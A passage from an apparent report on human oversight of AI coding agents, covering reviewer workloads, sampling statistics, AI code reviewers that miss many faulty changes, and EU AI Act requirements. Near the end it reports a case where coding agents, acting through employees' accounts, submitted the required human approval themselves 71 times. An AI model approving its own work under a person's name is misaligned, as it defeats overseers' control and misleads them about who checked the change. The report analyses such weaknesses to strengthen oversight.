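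In the last arrangement, the nine inspections take four and a half hours. If the three hard cases take ten minutes each, an hour remains for two random inspections.

Nine inspections a day is also close to the limit. If requests arrive at random and inspections fill a share u of the reviewer's time, the average wait before a half-hour inspection starts is 30 × u/(2(1 − u)) minutes. The wait is 15 minutes with six requests a day, 45 minutes with nine, and almost three hours with eleven. Twelve inspections would, in theory, just fit in the reviewer's day, but the queue would keep growing. A manager facing such delays would be tempted to let people approve from summaries.

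Random inspections help check the model that approves the other requests. Suppose the reviewer inspects 600 randomly chosen approved requests over several months, thoroughly enough to notice any fault, and finds none. The company can then be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.5 percent of approvals are bad, because 0.995⁶⁰⁰ is about 5 percent. But with 713 approvals a day, a rate of 0.5 percent would still mean an average of between three and four bad approvals a day.

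Sampling works better against a fault that an agent repeats. If one in ten jobs contains the same fault, and an inspector detects it in 60 percent of the faulty jobs inspected, 30 random inspections have an 84 percent chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.94³⁰). This may be too late for the jobs already finished, unless the company can still undo them.

An AI model could also do a cheap first inspection of every stage. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 code changes that had passed their original tests. Reviews by the largest, Opus, cost about 9 cents each on average. But even at its highest effort setting tested, every model accepted at least 45 percent of the 55 faulty changes, which had failed stricter tests. The true miss rate may be lower, because the original requests for 32 of those changes may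 not have required what the stricter tests checked. A company could use a model this way to find some errors, but shouldn't let it release a hold point alone.

The software company Assembled goes further and lets AI approve some code changes. Its *Code review bottlenecks* describes a system in which an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model review each change separately, and a third agent applies the company's policy and decides whether to approve it. The third agent uses the same model as the OpenAI reviewer, so it may miss the same problems.

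A model that finds more errors may also raise more false alarms. OpenAI accepted a lower detection rate in its code reviewer to reduce false alarms, because people bypass a check that is slow or noisy.

### What official guidance asks for

Principle 10 of the 2026 Singapore Consensus calls for people to make decisions at defined intervention points, matched to an action's risk and reversibility. This supports having a person inspect closing steps while a model handles routine requests. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code. Anthropic has made automatic approval the default for many users, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

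Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the people overseeing a system must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and intervene in, override or reverse what it does. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's suggestions even when those suggestions are wrong. The Act classifies systems largely by their use, so a coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it acts on its own.

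Article 14 sets no limit on how many requests one person may handle. Mitchell and colleagues criticise governance frameworks for listing what overseers must be able to do but including little on whether they realistically can do it. A company could partly address this by limiting how many requests each reviewer handles per day and regularly measuring how many planted errors each reviewer finds.

A rule that requires human approval also depends on knowing who approved. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup where coding agents worked through employees' accounts. In 71 cases, an agent submitted the "human" approval needed to add a change to the main version of the code, and the records looked the same as if the employee had approved it. A company can prevent this by giving agents their own accounts that cannot approve changes.
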